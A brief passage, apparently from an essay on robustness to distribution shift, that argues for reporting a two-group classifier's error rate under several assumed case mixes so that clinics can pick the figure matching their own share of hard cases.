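Defenders of robustness can answer that these are faults of a badly chosen set, and that ignoring shift has drawbacks too. They can also publish the result for several sets and let the user choose, much as Leamer wanted economists to do. For the two-group classifier, the developer could state that the error rate is 5.6% at the test's mix, at most 8.3% if no more than 35% of cases are hard, and at most 11% if no more than half are. Each figure is subject to sampling error and depends on the error rate within each group staying the same. A clinic that knows roughly what share of its cases are hard can then use the figure that applies to it, rather than a worst case for a very different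 clinic.
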